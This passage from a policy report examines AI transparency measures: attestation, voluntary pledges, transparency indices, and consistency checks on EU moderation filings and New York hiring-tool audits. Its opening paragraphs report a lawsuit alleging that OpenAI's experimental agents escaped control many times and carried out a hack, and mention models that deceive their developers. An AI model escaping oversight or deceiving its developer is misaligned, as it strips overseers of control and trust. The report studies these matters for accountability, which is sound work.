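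The statements at issue are assurances OpenAI gave its users and the public. Bonta alleges that the company said it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incidents.

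SB 53 would have been awkward to use. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack, an omission that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind it, considers a mistake. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth involves a model that deceives its own developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company changed its position in August.

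The older law may also be the more dangerous one for OpenAI. Vinyas gives its penalty as $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities. If a court counted every misled customer as a separate violation, the total for one entity would pass $1 million after 400 customers. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up its profits from unfair competition. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants an order to stop the risky activities as well.

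So a state can punish false statements about AI safety without a special law on filings, but the suit also shows the obstacles to doing so. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. If a developer doesn't know that it has lost control of its agents, its employees can't blow the whistle, and it can sign a false statement about its safety in good faith. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, although it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

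### Filings as evidence in later cases

The dated record that a filing creates is a better argument for liability than the size of the fines. A company makes its claims before anyone knows whether something will go wrong. If there is an accident later, investigators and injured people can compare what the company told the state with what its internal documents show it knew. The company can't easily deny making the claims, and a discrepancy may persuade a court that it acted dishonestly. The fine for the false filing would then be a small part of what the company stands to lose.

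This is roughly what happened to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023 another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. Its report the next day left out the dragging, although employees already knew about it.

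In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence the regulator's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It had already agreed to pay the regulator a $1.5 million civil penalty. Together, the two fines were small for a company that was spending billions. Cruise lost much more when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash, partly because the department concluded that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

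All four premises held for Cruise. A crash report that omits the dragging is misleading on any reasonable interpretation, and the car's cameras had recorded what happened. Several authorities were willing to act, and the company needed a permit that one of them could suspend. The premises hold much less well for a frontier developer's risk assessment, which usually contains judgements about what a model might do. If nothing goes wrong, nobody may ever compare those judgements with the facts. Neither SB 53 nor section 1428 provides for a permit that the state could withdraw from a developer that files false information.

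Using filings as evidence can also hurt companies that tell the truth. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop what they consider dangerous development. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they quote the companies' own warnings about AI. One is Anthropic's warning, in the document it filed with the federal securities regulator to sell shares to the public, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits use this warning, which they don't claim is false, as evidence that Anthropic knows how dangerous its work is.

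A lawyer who reads that complaint will probably advise the next developer to disclose less. Securities law limits how much the developer can withhold, because investors can sue over risks a company hid from them. SB 53 gives the public no similar right to sue, and the RAISE Act explicitly doesn't create one.

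## Attestation in voluntary commitments and transparency scores

AI companies also disclose a lot of information that no law requires. They answer questionnaires from international bodies, sign pledges at summits and send reports to researchers who score them. The organisers of these schemes rarely check whether the answers are true. Some ask for an attestation, and others accept the answers without one.

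### What a signature adds

Suppose Corvane writes on its website that it tests every new version of its hiring tool for bias. It then repeats the claim in a voluntary report and attests that the report is true. The attestation adds no evidence that the claim is true.

The attestation may still help. An employee who has to sign for the company might first ask the engineers whether they test every version, and correct the sentence if they don't. Corvane would also find it harder to dismiss the claim later as loose marketing.

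The signature is informative only if having to sign deters companies whose claims are false. The threat of removal from a web page probably deters fewer of them than a legal penalty would, especially if nobody checks for false answers. Older laws against misleading the public may still apply.

### What the OECD checks

The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework relies almost entirely on attestation. In 2023 the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include identifying risks and reporting publicly on what a system can do. The G7 then asked the OECD to monitor whether organisations adopt the code, and the OECD has collected and published their reports since February 2025. The original reporting form had 39 questions on topics such as risk assessment, security and the labelling of AI-generated content.

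The FAQ in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists three things that the organisation's staff, the Secretariat, will verify:

- the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction
- it has answered all the questions
- its supporting materials, such as links, are accessible.

The OECD Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD instead relies on each organisation to attest, when it submits its report, that the information is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

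Checking where an organisation is based is a narrow identity check, and the other two are completeness checks. A link that works but doesn't support the claim would pass, and the organisation could rewrite the linked page the next day.

The phrase "best of their knowledge" weakens the attestation further. A manager at Corvane who has never asked the engineers about testing could sign it honestly. California's exemption for honest mistakes is stricter, because the developer's statement must also have been reasonable. Organisations must report every 12 months, so an answer can be out of date for most of a year unless the OECD asks for an update.

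Organisations that file a report and commit to the code appear on the OECD's website, with their logos, under the "HAIP Brand". The OECD says the listing does not endorse their practices or certify that they comply with the code. It may remove an organisation that turns out to be ineligible, reports late or ignores requests for more information. It may also remove one that knowingly gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report.

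This last ground could be strong, because it covers a company that publishes a good policy and then ignores it. But the FAQ doesn't say who would investigate, and the Secretariat's three checks wouldn't reveal such a case. The OECD can ask for non-public evidence, so it could look into a complaint from a journalist or former employee.

### What the Hiroshima reports contain

The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, published by the Brookings Institution, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 of them, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one contributor had joined Amazon by the time the study was published, though the findings aren't favorable to large developers.

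The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one focused on its models. A customer comparing two suppliers might therefore find a company-wide policy in one report and facts about a single model in the other.

Most answers were also "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations often didn't separate what they already did from what they planned, and rarely gave figures such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the form, which often asked whether an organisation did something but not how. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and referred readers to their own policy documents.

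Vague answers make an attestation easy to give. Many organisations reported red-teaming, which means attacking their own systems to find weaknesses. That is true whether fifty specialists spend three months on it or two employees spend an afternoon. A company could honestly sign such a statement without telling a customer anything useful.

It isn't clear who uses the reports. About half of the people surveyed knew of the framework but not its details. Bogen and colleagues had recruited them through professional networks, where awareness is probably higher. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework filed a report. Those that did could benefit because writing the answers helped them find gaps and decide who was responsible for what. This may be the best argument for the scheme, since the benefit doesn't depend on outsiders believing the reports.

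For *How are AI developers managing risks?*, OECD analysts Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) drew on submissions from 20 organisations. Such material can show how developers say they manage risks, which is useful for spotting common practices, but it doesn't establish how they actually manage them.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the form on 28 May 2026 and demonstrated it on 2 June. According to OECD (2026), it is simpler for small companies and separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the relevant questions. It also covers agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and lets organisations refer to entries in an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft and a preparatory school.

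These changes should make the reports easier to compare, but none involves checking the answers. Bogen and colleagues had recommended that reports show which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, who did the review and what they found. The OECD could ask for this without auditing anything itself, but its list of changes doesn't include this request.

### The White House, Seoul and Paris pledges

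A pledge differs from an attestation because it concerns what a company will do, so nobody can judge its accuracy when the company signs. Someone has to check later whether the company kept the pledge, and the organisers often don't arrange for that.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limitations. The White House created no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to determine this from public documents.

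The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 gave enough evidence that it had done what it promised. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored each company, agreed on about 76% of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

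The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of the 30 points), and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have excellent security and say nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves.

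A company could earn a point without keeping its promise. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps in the right direction even if the company also did things that undermined those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government-run consortium, but only seven earned the next point, for a forum that actually shares information about risks. The average score for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks.

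The study also can't show whether the pledges changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but would have done that anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after signing a pledge, what they did to fulfil each part and in particular what they changed.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Wang and colleagues mention that the core of these commitments is a safety framework, a type of document that California and New York later made compulsory. Readers can easily see whether a company has published a framework, but they have more trouble judging whether it contains firm commitments and whether the company follows it, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

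The most recent pledge is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to create ways to shut models down (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives outside evaluators little access today could argue that it is keeping this promise. The signatories commit more firmly to meeting safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. That commitment could matter a lot, but only where an authority has such standards.

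The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them, which would be a kind of registry. The declaration doesn't say who would run it or whether anyone would check the findings.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. Sources differ slightly on who did sign. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, but the copy on Government.nl names nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the declaration is open to new signatories, which could explain the extra countries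 but not the missing company.

### Policies, practice and results

Readers of voluntary disclosures can easily mistake a published policy for evidence that the company followed it or that it worked. Suppose a developer publishes a policy that only 40 named employees may open the files containing its model weights, which shows what the developer says it intends. A reader would need something like the access logs, which record who opened the files and when, to check whether the developer followed the policy. To find out whether the policy worked, the developer could hire a team to try to steal the weights and report how far it got.

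Good evidence of one doesn't guarantee the others. The logs might show that nobody outside the group of 40 ever opened the files, while one of the 40 copied them for a competitor. Or the weights might be safe only because nobody has tried to steal them, so the absence of thefts would be weak evidence that the policy works.

An attestation that "we limit access to model weights" covers only the policy unless the company says more. A summary by the company of the logs or of the attempted theft would be more informative, though still unchecked.

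### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at the University of Tokyo once suggested scoring the Hiroshima reports, and Bogen and colleagues note that participating organisations objected. Another group of academics already scores developers of foundation models on what they disclose, in its Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other products.

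*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into a model, such as its data, computing power and cost. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested for them, and 36 concern its use after release. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

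Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched for information they had missed. Two team members then decided separately whether each disclosure was specific enough to earn a point, and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could respond with corrections and new information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

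Wan and colleagues describe no step for testing whether a disclosed fact is true. IBM earned a point by stating that one of its models cost about $10 million to build. The company has no obvious reason to misstate the figure, but it would have earned the same point if the real cost had been $20 million. Scorers can check a few indicators directly because the company discloses the item itself. If a company claims to have released its model weights, the scorers can see whether they are online.

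A high score shows that a company published a lot of specific information about one model. It doesn't show that the information is accurate. It also doesn't show that the model is safe, because a company gets the same credit for reporting poor results on a risk test as for reporting good ones. In some cases, a company can earn a point for information that isn't public by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

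A low score is also hard to interpret. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could reveal facts that the researchers could not find. They may also be more open in general. On six indicators based on public material, they still averaged 4.6 points, against 3.5 for the others.

Eight of the 13 companies listed their mitigations, the measures that developers add to make a model safer. Only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well these worked, and none released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

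The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but this exaggerates the decline in disclosure. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Many of the others became stricter, so a company no longer gets credit for saying that its language model can do "text generation". The group of companies also changed, and all those scored in 2024 had written their own reports.

Some of the decline was real. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower in 2025, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Some withheld facts about their new models that they had given for earlier ones. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data.

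### Whether disclosure has to come first

Defenders of these schemes can argue that disclosure has to come before verification, because nobody can test a claim that a company hasn't made. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, accept that transparency isn't enough on its own. They warn that companies can use it to avoid closer scrutiny or treat the score as a game, but they think it can do good if outside experts, auditors and the people affected use what companies disclose.

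The index does seem to prompt new disclosures. During the 2024 round, companies released previously unpublished facts on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Wang and colleagues found no disclosures about the security of model weights from 11 of 16 companies by the end of 2024, whereas Wan and colleagues credited eight of 13 with describing their security measures in 2025, partly because the index had prompted some to do so. The studies covered different companies and used different criteria, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

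The argument works best for facts that only the company knows, such as what data it used or who can open its files. It works less well for how a product behaves, because outsiders can often test that without the company's help. Bommasani and colleagues themselves cite the tests of three companies' face recognition systems that Buolamwini and Gebru published in 2018. The systems performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests a year later, all three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two companies that had not been in the original study had gaps about as large as the first three had started with. Publishing the test results probably prompted the improvement, and the researchers didn't need any filings from the companies.

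Some disclosures can also make later checks easier. In 2025 the index tightened its standard for reproducible evaluations to require that companies release their code and prompts. Anyone with access to the model could then rerun the tests and compare the results with the company's figures. Of the 13 companies, only IBM met this standard for its risk evaluations.

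## Consistency checks on filed records

Outsiders who can't test a system can still compare what a company has filed with other records of the same thing. This consistency check costs far less than an independent test. Researchers have tried it on hundreds of millions of filings by social media platforms in the EU, and on a much smaller scale with employers in New York City.

### The EU's record of moderation decisions

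Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post, hides it or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons and submit that statement to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. The duty to submit applied first to platforms with more than 45 million EU users and has covered smaller ones since February 2024.

The database isn't an AI registry, but two of its fields are about automation. Platforms state whether they used automated means to find the content and whether the decision itself was fully, partially or not automated. They fill in both fields themselves, so the accuracy of the answers depends on their willingness and resources.

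The DSA also makes large platforms publish regular transparency reports with totals for their moderation, so each company describes its moderation both decision by decision and in summary. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, compared all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms had filed in the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024, with each platform's latest report. Most of the contradictions they found were about automation.

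| Platform | Filed in the database | Published in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| X | No decisions automated | 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts automated |
| TikTok | 95% of removals automatic | 45% of removals automatic |
| Facebook | 99% of decisions partially automated, none fully | About 94% of removals automatic |
| Instagram | 93% of decisions partially automated, none fully | About 98% of removals automatic |
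| LinkedIn | 85% of removed content detected automatically | 99% of removed content detected automatically |

X (formerly Twitter) had the most inconsistencies. Its report covers 54 days, from late August to 20 October 2023, and its percentages imply that about 1.5 million of its 2.05 million actions were automated. In the 100 days of the study, X filed only 466,400 statements and marked all of them as manual.

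X could in theory have told the truth both times. The database covers only decisions that a platform has to explain to a user, so the totals don't have to match. If X had filed only its manual decisions, each statement could be accurate even though the database lacked the rest.

The other fields make it hard to believe that X moderated without any automation. X classified 99.8% of the content it acted on as synthetic media, a category meant for things like AI-generated images. In its report, however, 47% of the actions on content were about violent speech and 22% about abuse and harassment. X was also the only platform to state that it had acted on every item on the day the item was created. Moderators could hardly have found and judged all of those posts so quickly without automation.

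### Errors, definitions and implausible figures

Some mismatches have an innocent cause. Under the DSA, officials appoint organisations as "trusted flaggers" to notify platforms of illegal content. Snapchat attributed a few hundred of its statements to notices from trusted flaggers before officials had appointed any. It already ran its own programme with the same name, and Trujillo and colleagues think its staff confused the two. In this case, the comparison is enough to identify Snapchat's statements as the wrong record, because there were no DSA trusted flaggers yet to send notices.

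Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, filed no fully automated decisions, although it explains in its reports that its AI typically removes or demotes a post when it is confident enough that the post breaks the rules. The mismatch seems to come from the database's definition of "fully automated". Its instructions reserve that label for cases where "the entire decision-process was carried out without human intervention", but they don't define where the process begins and ends. Meta employs people to check how accurate its automated systems are, so it may have counted their work as human intervention.

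Trujillo and colleagues disagree with Meta's apparent reading of "fully automated", because no human takes part in acting on the particular post. They seem to be right, since people build and check every automated system, and hardly any decision could be fully automated on Meta's reading. Still, the Commission left the term open, and Meta may have sincerely believed both of its accounts.

The gap in TikTok's figures could partly be due to timing. Its report covers only September 2023, which overlaps the study period by six days. If TikTok greatly increased its use of automation that autumn, both figures could be correct. Such a rapid change seems unlikely, but the comparison doesn't rule it out.

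A figure can also look wrong without contradicting another record. On 5 October 2023 YouTube made 732,400 moderation decisions, compared with 112,800 on a typical day. Almost all of them disabled adverts, and YouTube filed them as manual. If a reviewer needed 30 seconds for each advert, the work would have filled about 760 eight-hour shifts. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. But perhaps an employee decided to ban a few large advertisers, and software then disabled all their adverts. Whether those decisions count as manual again depends on the definition, and readers can't tell from the database what happened.

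The form also caused some of the confusion. In 2023 it had no option for a decision about an account, so Facebook and Instagram filed more than half of their decisions under "other" and typed in that they concerned accounts. One date field could hold either the day someone posted an item or the day someone registered an account. A delay of 300 days might therefore mean that a platform was slow to remove a post or that it promptly suspended a 300-day-old account.

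Researchers can find more inconsistencies in a company's filings when the company publishes more information to check them against. X's transparency report was among the most detailed of the eight, which is partly why Trujillo and colleagues could find so much wrong with its filings. Snapchat's report had no detailed figures on automation, so nobody could check its filings on that point. A ranking of the platforms by their number of known inconsistencies would therefore partly reflect how much they had disclosed.

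### The database a year later

In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) studied the same eight platforms again. They analysed 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024, which included the European Parliament elections in June. To see whether the filings had improved, they compared the last 100 days of that period with the first 100 days of the database.

X's filings had barely changed. It still marked 99% of its decisions as entirely manual, filed most of them as synthetic media, and reported no delay.

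The platforms also remained vague, putting on average 41% of their decisions in a category called "scope of platform service", down from 43% in the first 100 days. The category covers matters as different as age limits, banned goods and nudity. YouTube and Snapchat used it much less than before, but Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more. All eight platforms filled in every required field, so their statements would pass a completeness check. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields that Tessa and colleagues examined.

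The researchers also found statements that could not be true, because they recorded content as moderated before it was published. TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn had all filed some. TikTok filed about 12,000 on 10 May 2024, or 0.1% of its statements that day. Even this small share can mislead a researcher, since a search for TikTok's fastest decisions would list these first.

Tessa and colleagues then checked the database against the risk assessments that the DSA requires, in which several platforms had described special measures for the elections. If the platforms had moderated more content or worked faster around the elections, the change should have appeared in the database. The researchers found no meaningful change, with one exception. On 11 September 2024, LinkedIn acted against an unusually large number of comments for election misinformation, weeks after people had posted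 them. The researchers could link this surge to the elections because LinkedIn had chosen the specific category for harm to elections. When TikTok suspended a mass of accounts in May, it gave such general reasons that the researchers couldn't tell whether the suspensions were related to the elections.

This doesn't show that the platforms made up their election measures. A platform that stops harmful posts from appearing may have no decision to file, and researchers can't recognise election-related removals filed under a vague category. There may also have been little to remove. Missing evidence in one record is a much weaker reason to doubt a claim than a conflicting figure would be.

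The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, and Tessa and colleagues count X's poor transparency among the reasons. The case covers how X moderates content as well as false entries. In 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Facebook and Instagram, partly over how they had handled risks to the European elections. Tessa and colleagues had expected to see shortcomings of this kind in the database but did not.

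### What agreement and disagreement can prove

If two records describe the same thing over the same period and in the same terms but disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Comparing them usually doesn't show which, as with the two sample sizes for Corvane's bias test. The contradiction between X's report and its database entries would fit equally well with a mistake in either. Most readers will assume that the report is right because the entries themselves are so implausible.

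Two records that agree can both be wrong if they share an error. Pinterest had the most consistent filings of the eight platforms, and its report even used the same three levels of automation as the database. This suggests good record-keeping, but if Pinterest takes both sets of figures from one internal log, and that log counts some automated decisions as manual, the report and the database will agree and both be wrong.

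The value of a match between two records depends on where the second one came from. Suppose an official is 70% confident in a figure that a platform has filed, then finds the same figure in the platform's annual report. If staff copied both from one log, the figures would match whether or not the log was right, so the official should remain 70% confident. Suppose instead that the second figure comes from an outsider's separate count, which would match a correct figure 90% of the time and an incorrect one 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the match multiplies the odds that the filed figure is correct by 18, and the official's confidence rises to about 98%.

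Companies can also learn to pass consistency checks. After reading the study, X could have removed its most embarrassing contradiction by copying the percentages from its report into its next batch of statements, without finding out whether the percentages were correct.

For moderation decisions, the best second record would be the posts, but the database doesn't link its statements to them, to protect users' privacy. Researchers can now apply through an EU portal for data that platforms don't publish, and Tessa and colleagues hope to use such data to check the statements.

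### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

In New York City, researchers had trouble finding even one record. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

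The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose a bank and a hotel chain both buy Corvane's tool for ranking applicants, and the bank gives the ranking more weight than anything else while the hotel chain gives it the same weight as the interview. Only the bank has to post an audit, but each company decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool.

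For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about any audits or notices the students had missed. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

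These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another company said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The law had changed that company's practices, but a count of posted audits wouldn't show this.

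The study's sample leaned towards employers that recruit Cornell University graduates, and the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. But a later search also found few audits. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had one.

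The audits that employers did post showed suspiciously little evidence of discrimination. An auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Of the 386 ratios in the posted audits, only nine were below 0.8.

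Auditors told the researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, of the hiring tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before the students began their search. The employer didn't reply when the researchers asked about it, and may have stopped using the tool.

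Employers have a financial reason to hide bad results. The law doesn't require a tool to reach any particular ratio, so an employer can comply by posting a terrible one. But a rejected applicant could then use that ratio as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost the employer much more than the fine for not posting, at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year. So even if every posted audit is accurate, someone who reads them all could still think the tools employers use are much better than they are.

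### The city's review and the Comptroller's

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. As part of the audit, the Comptroller's staff repeated a review that the department had already done, which was an unusually direct consistency check.

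According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 bias audits that companies had posted and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. Since both had the same material, the employers' secrecy can't explain the difference. The Comptroller blamed the department's methods. The department had a workbook for such reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't consult the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

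The Comptroller's 17 cases are only potential violations, and the department might have successfully disputed some of them. But its own count would be right only if it could have successfully disputed nearly all of them.

Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department had also received very few complaints. This wasn't good evidence that employers were complying, because when the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls were misrouted and never reached the department. Applicants also can't easily complain about a tool that no one has told them about. The lack of complaints therefore didn't confirm the department's review, which had also suggested that employers were mostly obeying the law but wasn't good evidence of it either.

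The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper reports that the department promised to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. A demonstration could show how much weight an employer gives to a score, which reviewers can't learn from the employer's website. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* described the department's larger budget, additional staff and new research and analytics division, and advised companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools.

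### Open data, second records and fixed fields

Trujillo and colleagues could check 353 million statements because anyone can download the database for free. The law also gave them a second account of the same decisions. Most of the form consists of fixed answers that a computer can count, so they could even measure how often each platform chose the vague "other".

New York's law doesn't provide a central collection of audits. Employers put them in website footers, FAQs and downloadable PDFs, among privacy notices and diversity statements. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer looking for an audit, and only 31% of the documents they identified as possible audits were audits. A second source of information also mattered in California, where journalists used what they already knew about the state's systems to challenge an inventory with no entries.

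Fixed fields would also let a registry run some of these checks itself before publishing anything. Tessa and colleagues recommend stricter validation rules for the DSA database and systematic checks for implausible values. A rule that rejects any statement dated earlier than the post it concerns would have stopped TikTok's 12,000 impossible statements. X's 466,400 statements would still have passed, because a moderator could easily have removed any one of those posts by hand on the day it appeared. They are implausible only when counted together, and the Commission would then have to ask X for an explanation.

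## How readers mistake a listing for approval

People rely on a listing when they act on it, for example by buying, approving or trusting the listed system. This is often reasonable. A rejected job applicant who wants to complain to Corvane, which sells a hiring tool, can take the firm's address from the registry, since Corvane gains little by misstating it. But an employer who buys the tool because it is registered is relying on a judgement about the tool that the registry's staff never made.

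Readers can misread a registry in at least four ways. An employer might assume that a government wouldn't list a biased tool. An official might read that Corvane tested its tool on 2,000 applicants and copy the number into a briefing as fact. A journalist who searches the registry for tools that score tenants and finds none might report that landlords don't use them. A purchasing manager might prefer Corvane to a rival because Corvane filed forty pages and the rival filed three.

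| Mistake | Who is likely to make it | Decision it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, therefore approved | Buyers and members of the public | Whether to buy or use a system |
| Documented, therefore true | Officials, researchers, and websites that import registry data | Whether to investigate, and which figures to repeat |
| Unlisted, therefore absent | Legislators and journalists | Whether a law or a news story is needed |
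| More disclosure, therefore safer | Investors and purchasing managers | Which company to choose |

Most of the evidence on these mistakes comes from registries and marks that are older than the AI ones.

### Patients who found a treatment on ClinicalTrials.gov

The US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of medical studies. Each study's sponsor or investigator supplies the information for its entry. People widely trust the site because a federal health agency operates it, according to Government Technology's *Government Website Lists 'Shady' Stem Cell Clinical Trials*.

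In 2015 three women aged between 72 and 88 went to a Florida clinic to be treated for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina that gradually destroys sight. Each paid $5,000. The clinic took fat from their abdomens, processed it to obtain stem cells and injected the result into both eyes at once, and all three women went blind. Bach (2017) reports that two of them had learned of the procedure from ClinicalTrials.gov, where the clinic had listed it as a study of safety and effects. Doctors who later examined the cases found no control group, follow-up plan or hypothesis based on laboratory work.

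Some of the women believed they were in a trial, although the consent form didn't mention one. KFF Health News' *Experimental Stem Cell Treatment Leaves Three Women Blind* attributes this belief to the listing. Medeiros (2017), in *Unregulated Stem Cell Treatments Can Be Dangerous*, adds that the women thought the trial was approved. These accounts are secondhand, and the women might have gone ahead without the listing, since they were losing their sight and the clinic offered hope. But the listing seems to have made an unproven treatment look like supervised research.

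The clinic's study remained on the site, later with a note that it had been "withdrawn prior to enrollment". This may be technically correct if the clinic never formally enrolled the women, but a researcher who relied on the note would wrongly conclude that nobody had received the injections.

Other clinics used the registry in the same way. Turner (2017), in *ClinicalTrials.gov, stem cells and 'pay-to-participate' clinical studies*, showed that American businesses were using it to recruit paying clients for stem-cell treatments that the Food and Drug Administration had not approved. Turner counted at least 18 such listings, according to the Daily Herald. One company sought 3,000 participants with conditions ranging from Parkinson's disease to erectile dysfunction. Its listing didn't mention that the company charged them $6,000 or more, according to EuroStemCell's *U.S. Businesses using ClinicalTrials.gov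 to market unproven and unlicensed stem cell interventions*.

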